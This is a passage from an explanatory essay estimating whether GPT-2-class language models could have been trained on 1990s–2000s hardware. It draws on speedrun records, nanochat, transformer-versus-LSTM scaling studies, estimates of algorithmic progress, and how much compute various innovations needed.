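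Someone in 2005 could not have used today's cheaper hardware, and most of the optimizations are for chips that didn't exist. Better algorithms and better data would still have helped, by a combined factor of 40. That factor is consistent with the operation counts, since 40 times the January run is 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which falls between Dynomight's figure and the higher guesses. But Byrnes writes that he put the post together quickly, has no experience of training language models and did not examine the nanochat case in detail, so the individual factors are not well supported, although the total is.

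The NanoGPT speedrun, a separate contest, gives a firmer estimate of how much algorithms have improved. Competitors train a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting web text. They all use the same text and the same hardware, eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. An automated research system from the company Recursive has also set a record in the contest, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*.

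Most of the 31-fold gain in less than two years was catching up, because the contest started from a design close to the 2019 original. Spread over the seven years since then, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year. Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, in separate analyses that METR cites, put the yearly saving in operations at 1.6- to 1.7-fold. Their totals since 2019 differ much more, with Whitfill getting a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware and Gundlach a 75-fold fall in cost.

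METR sorted the records by where each idea came from. Techniques that contestants took directly from a paper or software library sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted techniques 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. One of the invented ideas, the Muon optimizer, has since been used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2. Other techniques probably work only at this size, and the records don't include failed attempts.

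At 1.6-fold a year, better algorithms would have cut the computation needed by a factor of 27 over seven years, more than five times Byrnes's estimate. The two estimates can't both be right about nanochat. If training it took 23 times fewer operations than training GPT-2, a factor of 27 leaves nothing for better data to explain. Even the highest guess for GPT-2, 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, leaves only a factor of 2. Some of the disagreement must come from contestants tuning everything to one small model and one target. The rest could be because Byrnes overestimates the contribution of data, which matters because better algorithms would have been easier to use in 2005 than better datasets.

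The speedrun took 1.43 minutes on eight H100s, which can do at most about 7 × 10^17 FLOP in that time with 16-bit numbers. That is about one and a half times the compute used to train AlexNet in 2012. A teraflop supercomputer of the late 1990s could have done the same amount in 26 days at 30% utilization, or 79 days at 10%. So the smallest GPT-2, though not the full one, could have been trained before 2000 with methods from 2026. This estimate doesn't show whether a transformer that small would have beaten the language models of the time.

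### Was there enough text, and was it good enough?

OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit opened in June 2005, so this method of choosing pages was not available that year. The reader of Dynomight's post who doubted that anyone could have gathered the text in 2005 mistakenly described it as upvoted Reddit comments.

Enough text existed in the 2000s to train a GPT-2-class model. In 2006 Google published counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of public web pages, about 150 times as much text as GPT-2's training set. A laboratory without a search engine would have had to gather its own. Eight million pages at 50 kilobytes each come to 400 gigabytes, which would take four days to download over a 10-megabit connection, and the extracted text would have fit on one hard drive. The best-known research collection,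 the English Gigaword archive of newswire, had about 1.7 billion words, roughly a quarter of what GPT-2 used.

Better methods don't need more text than that. The January nanochat run took 16,704 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or 8.8 billion tokens, which is 35 to 40 gigabytes of text. It used that text once, while GPT-2 probably trained on a similar amount many times over.

The content of nanochat's training data is a bigger problem for the estimate than the amount. Until March 2026, nanochat trained on FineWeb-Edu. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, scored 460,000 web pages for educational quality from 0 to 5. A small classifier trained to imitate those scores then picked 1.3 trillion tokens from a much larger crawl. On MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed almost ten times fewer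 tokens to match one trained on Matrix, a rival dataset.

So the January recipe depends on a 2024 language model, Llama 3 70B. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 6 × 10^24 FLOP. BlueGene/L would have needed about 700 years for that at Linpack speed. According to nanochat's notes, Karpathy tried replacing FineWeb-Edu with plain FineWeb and with two other collections, and got worse results each time, so the choice of text clearly matters.

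The text behind the March records is even further from anything available in 2005. It comes from ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token collection from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its makers sorted text into 1,000 topic groups and, according to Hugging Face's description, used one classifier to detect advertisements and another to judge educational value. They chose the mixture by training many small transformers on different blends. ASAP Seminar's *CLIMB talk* lists 1.3 trillion tokens of raw material, 500 billion of them synthetic, and NVIDIA says it produced this kind of text by rephrasing web pages. It is unclear how much of the synthetic text ended up in ClimbMix, but some of the text used to train the fastest nanochat models was probably written by another language model. This is a good reason to base the 2005 estimate on the January run rather than the newer records.

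People could have done part of what Llama did by scoring the 460,000 pages themselves. At a minute a page, that takes 7,700 hours, or about four years of work for one person, which is less than the labeling effort behind ImageNet. A cruder classifier could have looked only at which words a page contained, as email spam filters already did in 2005. The Open Directory Project could have substituted for Reddit's votes. By 2005 its volunteer editors had listed more than four million websites they thought worth visiting, and a crawler could have started from their links.

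Nobody knows how much of the benefit such methods would have captured. In the worst case, the 2005 team gets none of Byrnes's eightfold gain from better data, and the January run needs 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP. That would take BlueGene/L 48 days at 30% utilization and the Earth Simulator about a year, which pushes the date back to 2005, but no later. The speedrun avoids this problem because its contestants train on plain FineWeb, which its creators filtered with simple rules rather than Llama's scores.

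### A GPT-4-sized run in 2012

Epoch AI makes the largest claim of this kind, estimating that 16 million graphics cards of the model used to train AlexNet could have done a GPT-4-sized run of 10^26 FLOP in 2012. Its simulator models how long the cards spend on arithmetic and on waiting for data from one another. In the simulation, with no limit on cost, 10^26 FLOP is the largest run the cards could finish in three months while staying above 80% of their best sustainable speed despite the waiting.

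The simulator also calculates how to divide the job. Its plan uses 1,024 copies of the network, each trained on different text. It divides each copy into 32 consecutive blocks of layers and splits the work of each block among 512 cards, for a total of 16.8 million cards. Several inputs are guesses that Epoch AI labels as speculative, including the communication delay between cards and the assumption that a card can sustain 85% of its rated speed.

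"Could" here means only that slow connections between the cards would not have stopped the run, not that anyone could have organized it. The $5 billion estimate covers the cards at $300 each but not the two million computers needed to hold them. At 244 watts apiece, the cards would have drawn about 4 gigawatts, the output of four large nuclear reactors. If each card lasted ten years on average, one would have failed every 19 seconds, and the simulation does not model failures. The run would also have needed trillions of words of text and a network design first published in 2017.

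At 30% utilization, 244 of those cards could have performed GPT-2's 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. At Epoch AI's price, they would have cost $73,000, in the same range as the $120,000 the run would have cost on Titan. Nanochat's January recipe would have needed only eleven cards, costing about $3,300, and Krizhevsky already had two in his bedroom.

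## Do modern methods help at the scale old machines could handle?

On a 2005 supercomputer, nanochat's recipe would have cut the computing needed to train a GPT-2-class model by a factor of about 23. But a researcher in the 1970s or 2000s usually had one ordinary computer, or a share of one, and a method that saves a lot of computing in a large run may save little in a small one.

### Transformers on vintage computers

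In *ATTN/11*, the programmer dbrll trained a transformer in 2026 on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer with 32 kilobytes of memory. The network has one layer and 1,216 parameters, and it learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits, turning 47496365 into 56369474. The task suits attention because each digit's new position depends only on its original position. dbrll kept attention and a residual connection but left out the other usual parts of a transformer, such as normalization.

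The first version, written in Fortran, needed 1,500 training steps, which dbrll estimated would take 6.5 hours on the real machine. That was too long in the 1970s, when many users shared each computer. Giving each part of the network its own step size cut this to 600 steps and an estimated 2.5 hours. The step size was 0.08 for the attention weights, 0.01 for the numbers representing digits and positions, and 0.0025 for the output layer. Adam would have adjusted the step sizes automatically, but its two running averages would have taken up scarce memory, and each update needs a square root and a division, both slow on a PDP-11.

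dbrll then rewrote the program in assembly language with fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as whole numbers of some small unit. The forward pass counts in units of 1/256, so it stores 1.5 as 384. The backward pass uses units of 1/32,768, because the corrections are much smaller. The master copy of each parameter has 32 bits and counts in units of 1/65,536. A correction of 0.0001 would round to zero in units of 1/256, but the master copy can record it as 7 units.

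Softmax needs exponentials, which this machine computes slowly, so dbrll stored 256 precomputed values of e^(−x), for x between 0 and 8, in a table that the program can read with a single instruction. The finished program reached full accuracy in 350 steps and 5.5 minutes, then reversed all ten test sequences. The run was about 70 times faster than the first estimate, with roughly a factor of 4 from taking fewer steps and a factor of 16 from making each step faster.

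EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes an easier task from December 2024, running already-trained models. The company bought a Pentium II computer with 128 megabytes of memory on eBay for £118.88 and ran small models with Llama's architecture on it. A model with 260,000 parameters produced 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million produced about one. EXO Labs estimated that a model with a billion parameters, which would not fit in memory, would produce one token every 108 seconds.

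Training a model takes far more computation than running it. The speed of the 15-million-parameter model implies that the Pentium II did about 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s. Training the same model on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take about 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP, or 28 years on that computer.

These projects prove that a transformer's arithmetic doesn't need modern chips, but they are weak evidence that transformers would have been useful on old ones. At six operations per connection, training ATTN/11 took about 2 × 10^7 operations. Training GPT-2 took some 50 trillion times as many, which would take the PDP-11 about 500 million years. dbrll and EXO Labs also did not compare their models with older methods. A few lines of ordinary code can reverse eight digits, so a transformer that did it in 1975 would have given nobody a reason to build a larger network.

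### The transformer against an older design

A better test is to train an old design and a new one at several sizes and check whether the gap between them changes. Hans Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Their old design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM processes a passage one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers that summarizes what came before. At each token, learned gates control how much of the summary to keep and how much to overwrite.

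The team trained networks of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on text from the web, with the same tokens for both designs and 40 tokens of text per parameter. They tuned the step size separately for each design, trying eight values at each of eleven network sizes. The score was the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the tokens that the network had to predict. For each design, a formula of this form fitted the results closely:

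L − 1.9 = A / C^α

L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A was 86.2 and α was 0.093 for a modern transformer, compared with 39.7 and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute reduces the part of the loss above 1.9 by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The transformer's lead therefore grows with compute, so the transformer is a scale-dependent method.

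Most of the later refinements to the transformer lack this property. A transformer built roughly as in 2017 had an α of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's.

### What a transformer would have saved in 2005

Suppose that somebody trains an LSTM with a budget of C, and that a transformer reaches the same loss with f times less compute. Setting the two losses equal gives f:

39.7 / C^0.067 = 86.2 / (C / f)^0.093, so f ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

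Each tenfold increase in the budget nearly doubles the saving. The formula is approximate because it uses rounded exponents. It gives a saving of about 7-fold for the small runs in which Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9-fold.

The 2005 Pentium 4 that sustained 9 × 10^8 FLOP/s would have done 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP in a month. Putting that and two larger budgets into the formula gives:

| Budget in 2005 | Compute (FLOP) | Compute saved by a transformer |
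|---|---|---|
| One Pentium 4 for a month | 2.3 × 10^15 | 5-fold |
| 400 Pentium 4s for a month, ignoring communication | 9 × 10^17 | 25-fold |
| BlueGene/L for 138 days | 10^21 | 180-fold |

The person with one computer would have gained only about a thirty-sixth as much as someone with the supercomputer. After a month, the transformer would still have had a noticeably lower loss than the LSTM, about 5.1 compared with about 5.6. The LSTM would have done better only below about 10^13 FLOP, or about three hours of work for the Pentium.

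This is a milder trap than Branwen's, in which the better method loses every comparison people are able to run. But the comparison overstates the advantage anyone could have seen in 2005, because both networks used the AdamW optimizer from 2017 and carefully tuned step sizes. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent made a small transformer 1.67 times less efficient, and the team found it "nearly impossible" to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent when it processed more than 128 passages at once. A few losses like these would erase a fivefold advantage.

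Neither model would have been good. A loss of 5.1 is like choosing at random among 165 equally likely tokens. The method to beat in 2005 was also a model built from counts of word sequences, not the LSTM, and the team did not test one.

The 180-fold figure for BlueGene/L is much less certain than the fivefold one. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), all the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends four powers of ten beyond the data. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They used passages of only 128 tokens, which may favor the LSTM because attention helps more with long passages.

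### How fast did algorithms improve?

The best-known estimate of progress in language models implies much larger savings in compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical formula to published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The formula treats each model as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really had, by a factor that grows at a steady rate each year. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that rate compounds to a reduction of about 22,000-fold.

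Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues call the figure a naive extrapolation and write that their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold. They also warn that recent innovations might do little for much smaller models.

Gundlach and his colleagues tested individual innovations at small scale and found a combined gain far below 22,000-fold. In runs of about 10^15 FLOP, the innovations they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, together cut the compute needed 7.9-fold. They multiplied this by estimates from other research: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The resulting 76-fold gain is probably too high for an old machine. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which the benefit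 of mixture-of-experts networks grows with compute, reaching 7-fold or 20-fold in large runs. Without the mixture-of-experts estimate, the total is 38-fold.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the figure they use for a 2023 training budget, their estimate is 3,360-fold:

3,360 ≈ 352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of network size and text) × 2.6 (everything else)

The second factor comes from a correction in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper. Following OpenAI's advice from 2020, developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they trained on. According to Forethought, the mistake made almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP but about a tenfold difference at the frontier, so the correction wouldn't have helped anyone in 2005 unless they had a supercomputer for weeks.

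On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain. The 2026 conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave the total as 6,930-fold, and a later revision lowered it to 3,360-fold. The total depends heavily on the slopes of the two curves, and could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller.

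The two groups disagree mainly because the formula of Ho and colleagues assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute at every size. Suppose the transformer is 10 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 100 times as efficient at 2025 scale, and nobody invents anything in between. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in those seven years, which looks like algorithmic progress of 1.4-fold a year. Byrnes gives a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and concludes that the eight-month halving is mostly an artifact of the estimation method. He thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, have reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold since 2018.

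Ho and colleagues considered this possibility by trying formulas in which the slopes could differ or change over time. These predicted the data about as well as the formula they chose. Their data could not settle the question because newer methods and more compute arrived together.

For old machines, the relevant measure is how much efficiency improved at a small, fixed compute budget. In the first version of the Gundlach study, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as budgets grew. Forethought calculated from that study that the rise was 155-fold with the budget held at 10^18 FLOP, so compute needs halved every 13 months instead of every 7. Even this slower improvement was not steady, since nearly all of it came from a single change, the switch to transformers.

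Parker Whitfill has also objected that the formula behind the 2024 estimate treats all laboratories as equally skilled in any given year. If they aren't, the true rate could be faster, or up to nine times slower. An Epoch AI essay in which Ho revisits the estimate calls this objection potentially devastating. Ho nevertheless now guesses that compute needs fall about tenfold a year, counting the further training that chatbots receive after learning to predict text. He thinks much of this comes from better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a rate of 2- to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study, which matches the original confidence interval. None of these rates applies to a 2005 budget, because they come mostly from models far larger than anyone could have trained then.

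### Better data and other help for small models

Dwarkesh Patel and Han separated the effect of data from that of algorithms in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, with budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. BlueGene/L could have done the largest run in about a day and a half at 30% utilization.

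They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 text reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with the 2019 text, and the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold compared with GPT-2's. Using both reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, less than the 44-fold that comes from multiplying the two reductions. Seven years at that rate gives 23-fold, the same as nanochat's reduction over GPT-2. The agreement is partly luck, since the tests differ, but it supports a reduction in the tens for a run of this size.

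The speedrun's improvement of 1.6-fold a year excludes gains from data, so it should be compared with the recipes alone, which improved 1.24-fold a year. The recipes may have improved more slowly because most of them were meant for larger models than the speedrun's.

Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for bad text. Forethought cites a study that also found filtering helps at small compute budgets, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, the benefit of better data shrinks with scale, while the transformer's grows, and someone with an old machine would have had the most to gain from better data. But some of the best filters, like the one behind nanochat's January run, depend on later language models.

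The same difficulty affects a result that seems to contradict the slow progress of small models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. It attributes only a 7.5-fold reduction to algorithmic advances shared by all developers, and the rest to advances particular to certain developers and models. One way to save so much compute is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, but a laboratory in 2005 had no larger model to imitate. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated for 3% of the training compute.

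Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known innovations into compute-independent methods, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent methods, which give most of their benefit in large runs. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent and estimated from the translation results in the original 2017 paper that it cut the compute needed 20- to 50-fold. They also tested several smaller changes on copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table gives the factor by which each change reduced the compute needed to match the unmodified model, so a number below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

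| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalization rescales the numbers inside the network for each token to keep training stable, and rotary encoding helps attention take account of how far apart two tokens are. Sanderson's group calls both methods compute-independent. It calls the other two compute-dependent. These two simplify attention to reduce memory use or computation on long passages, and they hurt the smaller model's performance but had almost no effect on the larger one's.

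The results fit the two groups only loosely. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the network roughly doubled in size, so these methods also depend on scale, but they help small networks more. That would be an advantage on old machines. The evidence covers only two network sizes, and the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, while fully training the full-size model takes about 600,000.

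Savings like these also tend to overlap. When Gundlach and his colleagues measured four refinements to the transformer one at a time, the results implied a combined saving of 3.55-fold, but all four together saved only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its parts don't suit each other, so measuring the engine's importance this way would overestimate it.

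### Enlarging a 2003 language model

Karpathy applied modern methods to the 1989 digit reader but kept it small. In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) both modernized and enlarged the language model that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2003. The 2003 model represents each of the last five words as a list of numbers, joins the lists end to end and passes them through one tanh layer. It then uses softmax to give every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

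Sun and Iyyer trained several versions on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Version | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 design | 32 million | 216.0 |
| 2003 design, enlarged | 221 million | 128.2 |
| Modernized, 1 layer | 123 million | 52.8 |
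| Modernized, 16 layers | 148 million | 31.7 |
| Transformer | 148 million | 25.0 |

The modernized versions add residual connections, layer normalization, dropout, ReLU and Adam. They also take in more words at a time, along with a summary of the earlier text. On the scale of the loss, making the old network seven times as large gave about 27% of the improvement in perplexity from 216 to 31.7. The rest came from the newer methods, which also made it possible to use more layers.

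Size alone would not have been enough. The 16-layer network had a perplexity of 660 without residual connections, and 418.5 with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Either change alone made it worse than the small 2003 design, which had a perplexity of 216. If Bengio's group had used a modern graphics card to stack sixteen layers, they would probably have concluded that deeper networks do not work for language.

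The modernized network took 32 hours to train on four GTX 1080 Ti cards. If the cards ran at 30% of their rated speed, that is about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, three times AlexNet's total. Ignoring communication between machines, the 400 Pentium 4s would have needed about seven weeks, and a single one more than fifty years. Sun and Iyyer also trained a modernized network with only 13 million parameters on a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles, but they report no result for the 2003 design on that collection. Comparing the old and new methods at that size would be more relevant to an ordinary computer of the time.

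Hardware had limited Bengio's 2003 model to five words of context. When Sun and Iyyer shortened the context available to their 16-layer networks, a modernized version of that model beat the transformer at lengths below about twenty tokens. The transformer did better with more text. On a test in which the right word depends on something much earlier in the passage, it got 30.6% of the answers right, against 0.4% for the modernized model. A researcher whose computer could handle only a few words at a time would have had good reason to choose Bengio's design.

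## Could the methods have been found without later hardware?

Calculations of what an old machine could have trained start from a recipe that already works. Someone in 1989 or 2005 would have had to find that recipe first. Branwen's Catch-22 is that nobody will pay for the necessary failures before seeing a success. The time those failures would have taken depends on how many there were and how long each one ran, and Karpathy's work on the digit reader allows a rough estimate for 1989.

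### The 1989 search, run by run

Karpathy reported five versions of the digit reader trained on the original amount of data. They took 23, 23, 23, 60 and 80 passes, or 209 in total. LeCun's group needed three days for 23 passes, so the five runs would have kept its workstation busy for:

209 / 23 × 3 days ≈ 27 days

AdamW's extra arithmetic would have added about a week. Karpathy's laptop did 23 passes in 90 seconds, so it needed less than 15 minutes for all five.

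Twenty-seven days is a small part of a research project, but it understates the time the search needed. Karpathy mentions other attempts, such as longer training without shifted pictures and a tiny transformer, but doesn't say how many. He also knew from the start which methods had worked for other people. If a researcher in 1989 had needed 100 more trials of average length, about 42 passes each, the workstation would have taken five and a half days per trial, or a year and a half in total.

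The search gets longer still if some changes work only in combination. Cross-entropy slightly raised the error count when Karpathy added it, ReLU did little alone, and extra training passes helped only when the pictures were shifted. Someone testing one change at a time would probably have rejected all three. With ten candidate changes, trying every combination takes 2^10 = 1,024 runs.

| Search | 1989 workstation | Karpathy's laptop |
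|---|---|---|
| The five reported runs | 27 days | 14 minutes |
| 100 more trials | 1.5 years | 4.5 hours |
| Every combination of ten changes | 15 years | 2 days |

More workstations would have shortened the search, because separate trials can run at the same time. Six would have finished the 100 trials in three months. Twenty would have finished them in 27 days, running five rounds of twenty and starting each round from the best result of the previous one. Matching the laptop's total output would have taken 2,880 workstations, and each three-day run would still have taken three days. A laboratory of AT&T's size could reasonably have provided six workstations for three months, so the computing time needed for the search is a weak explanation for this particular delay.

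Faster hardware saves less time when researchers spend longer working on each experiment. If each idea takes a researcher a day to work out, code and interpret, 100 ideas take 100 working days on the laptop, where each run takes three minutes. They take only slightly longer on six workstations, which finish runs about as fast as the researcher has ideas. But if each trial only changes a setting, such as the step size, and needs ten minutes of attention, 100 trials take 21 hours on the laptop and three months on the six workstations.

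Writing the code was also slower in 1989. LeCun's group wrote its network in Lisp, using a simulator that Léon Bottou and LeCun had built the year before. A search that needed little machine time may still have taken a lot of programming.

### How much computing the discoveries used

With a digit reader ten times as large, the 100 trials would have taken one workstation 15 years. The size of the experiments that produced the later methods therefore matters. Sutskever said they were small in *Ilya Sutskever*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast (Patel, 2025). He said that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he compared to about two of today's.

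The transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), reports using only eight Nvidia P100 cards, all in one machine. Training took 12 hours for the base model and three and a half days for the large one. Sutskever's conversion is about right, or even generous, since 64 P100s had a combined 32-bit rating of 6.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is less than the 16-bit rating of a single H100.

But hardware that was small in 2017 would have been enormous a few years earlier. The eight cards were rated at 8.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, more than twice the measured speed of the Earth Simulator of 2002. AlexNet's two cards were three times as fast as the teraflop supercomputer of the late 1990s. Sutskever's examples show that people made discoveries without the largest machines of their own day, but not that they could have made them on the machines of the previous decade.

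Sutskever agrees about the earlier period. He told Patel that people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but could give only a very small demonstration "that did not convince anyone", so the bottleneck was compute. Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales, and asked how a laboratory with 50 ideas would recognize the next transformer. Sutskever replied that proving an idea doesn't require the largest possible amount of compute. He has a stake in that answer, since his company has raised $3 billion and competes with others that have raised much more.

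The landmark systems took surprisingly similar times to train. The digit reader took three days in 1989, AlexNet five to six days in 2012, and the big transformer three and a half days in 2017. Researchers seem to have made their networks as large as they could train in the time they were willing to wait. If their failed runs took about as long as their final ones, faster chips let them run larger experiments rather than more of them each year, and a better method was more likely to show its advantage at a larger scale. By Hernandez and Brown's count, the transformer needed one-ninth of the compute that Google's translation system of the year before needed to reach the same quality, so eight GPUs were plenty to show that it was better.

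### Half the innovations under a GPT-2 budget

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to train two open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including those in side experiments. He also recorded the hardware's speed where the paper gave it. He wanted to learn whether legal limits on computing would slow AI research, but his data also help show whether earlier machines could have run these experiments.

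Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute. If the cap is set at Dynomight's figure of 10^21 FLOP, 18 of the 36 innovations fit. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would also have ruled out only about half.

The share is less encouraging for a researcher working in 2005. Nine of the 18 innovations used almost no operations, but seven of those nine are ways to spread a training run over many chips. The inventors of those seven needed only brief tests, but they needed to run them on machines at least 18 times as fast as BlueGene/L. Barnett gives a hardware speed for 23 innovations, and only five of them used a machine no faster than BlueGene/L was in 2005.

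But a slower machine can run for longer. The table converts Barnett's totals into running times for six changes to the network, its training text or its training rule, and for the Chinchilla work on balancing network size against the amount of training text. The conversion assumes that BlueGene/L runs at 30% of its measured speed and that the Pentium 4s lose no time to communication.

| Innovation | Published experiments (FLOP) | BlueGene/L | 400 Pentium 4s |
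|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splitting text into fragments), 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 1 day | 10 months |
| AdamW, 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2 days | 1.5 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 6 days | 3.5 years |
| RMSNorm (a simpler layer normalization), 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 19 days | 12 years |
| SwiGLU (a replacement for ReLU), 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 11 weeks | 49 years |
| Rotary position encoding, 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 13 days | 8 years |
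| Chinchilla, 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 40 years | 9,000 years |

BlueGene/L could have repeated the first six sets of experiments in about four months. An ordinary company's cluster could have run the experiments for byte-pair encoding and perhaps AdamW.

These figures cover the experiments that researchers published. Barnett calls them a lower bound on the compute the researchers used, because he could not count failed experiments and early exploration. He also leaves out the earlier work on which each innovation rests. For example, the transformer's designers used byte-pair encoding, residual connections and the attention mechanism that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced for translation in 2014, and the experiments behind those methods took compute too. However, the compute necessary to find each innovation could have been lower than these figures. Barnett found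 that researchers with faster hardware used more operations, and he thinks that people short of compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

Nobody has published how much compute the transformer's failed experiments used relative to its successful ones. If the team's unreported work used ten times as much compute as its published experiments, BlueGene/L would have needed about two months to repeat it. If it used a hundred times as much, BlueGene/L would have needed a year and a half, and Branwen's trap begins to seem plausible.

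An automated search can take far more computation than that. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) calculates how much went into a later project in which a program tried out variations on the transformer's design. The search ran for 979 million training steps, equivalent to 274,120 hours on a machine with eight P100s. That is 31 years, or about 23,000 times as long as it takes to train the base transformer once. People who design networks by hand try far fewer versions, and an automated search is weak evidence of how many they need.

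The Muon optimizer took relatively little compute to find. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, it cut the NanoGPT speedrun record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024. It also works in much larger models, so half-hour runs are sometimes enough to find a widely useful method. But half an hour on eight H100s is equivalent to one or two days on BlueGene/L, the fastest computer of 2005, so someone using that machine could have tried a few such ideas in a week.

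AI companies also face the question of whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of machines. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines this question for Chinese and open-model companies, which have much less compute than their leading American rivals and find experiments harder to run. Barnett's list offers one piece of evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed five of the innovations in its own model, and four of them used between 9 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, around a hundred times as much as GPT-2's training. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its rivals but still used far more compute than anybody had in 2005, though it may not have needed to.

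### Ideas that people found and left alone

Some of the methods had already been published, and there are two possible explanations for the delay. Sutskever's is that ideas were plentiful but convincing proof was scarce, because it required bigger computers. The other is that the parts were spread across separate fields and nobody combined them. Three early ideas fit these explanations differently.

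Seppo Linnainmaa described the method behind backpropagation in 1970, in a Finnish-language master's thesis at the University of Helsinki on how rounding errors build up in long calculations. In 1974 Paul Werbos proposed a similar method in his doctoral thesis at Harvard, as a tool for prediction in the behavioral sciences. Most neural network researchers took it up only after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their paper on it in 1986.

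Slow hardware can't explain the sixteen years between Linnainmaa's method and the 1986 demonstrations. In one demonstration, a network with two hidden units learned to tell whether a row of six binary digits was symmetrical. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, or roughly 10^7 operations. The 1970s minicomputer that dbrll programmed did twice as many in five and a half minutes. Someone could have given the same demonstration in the early 1970s by combining Linnainmaa's method with Rosenblatt's networks.

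The evidence on whether ReLU needed later hardware is mixed. Fukushima used rectified units in 1969, but he set the network's connections by hand, so his work didn't test whether they help training, which is where ReLU's advantage lies. Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton argued for training with them in 2010. The 1989 digit reader was too small to benefit much from switching to ReLU. But the AlexNet team measured its sixfold speedup on a four-layer network with tiny images, and an experiment of that size could have been run before 2010. Cireşan's group had the graphics cards to try ReLU and was still using tanh in 2011.

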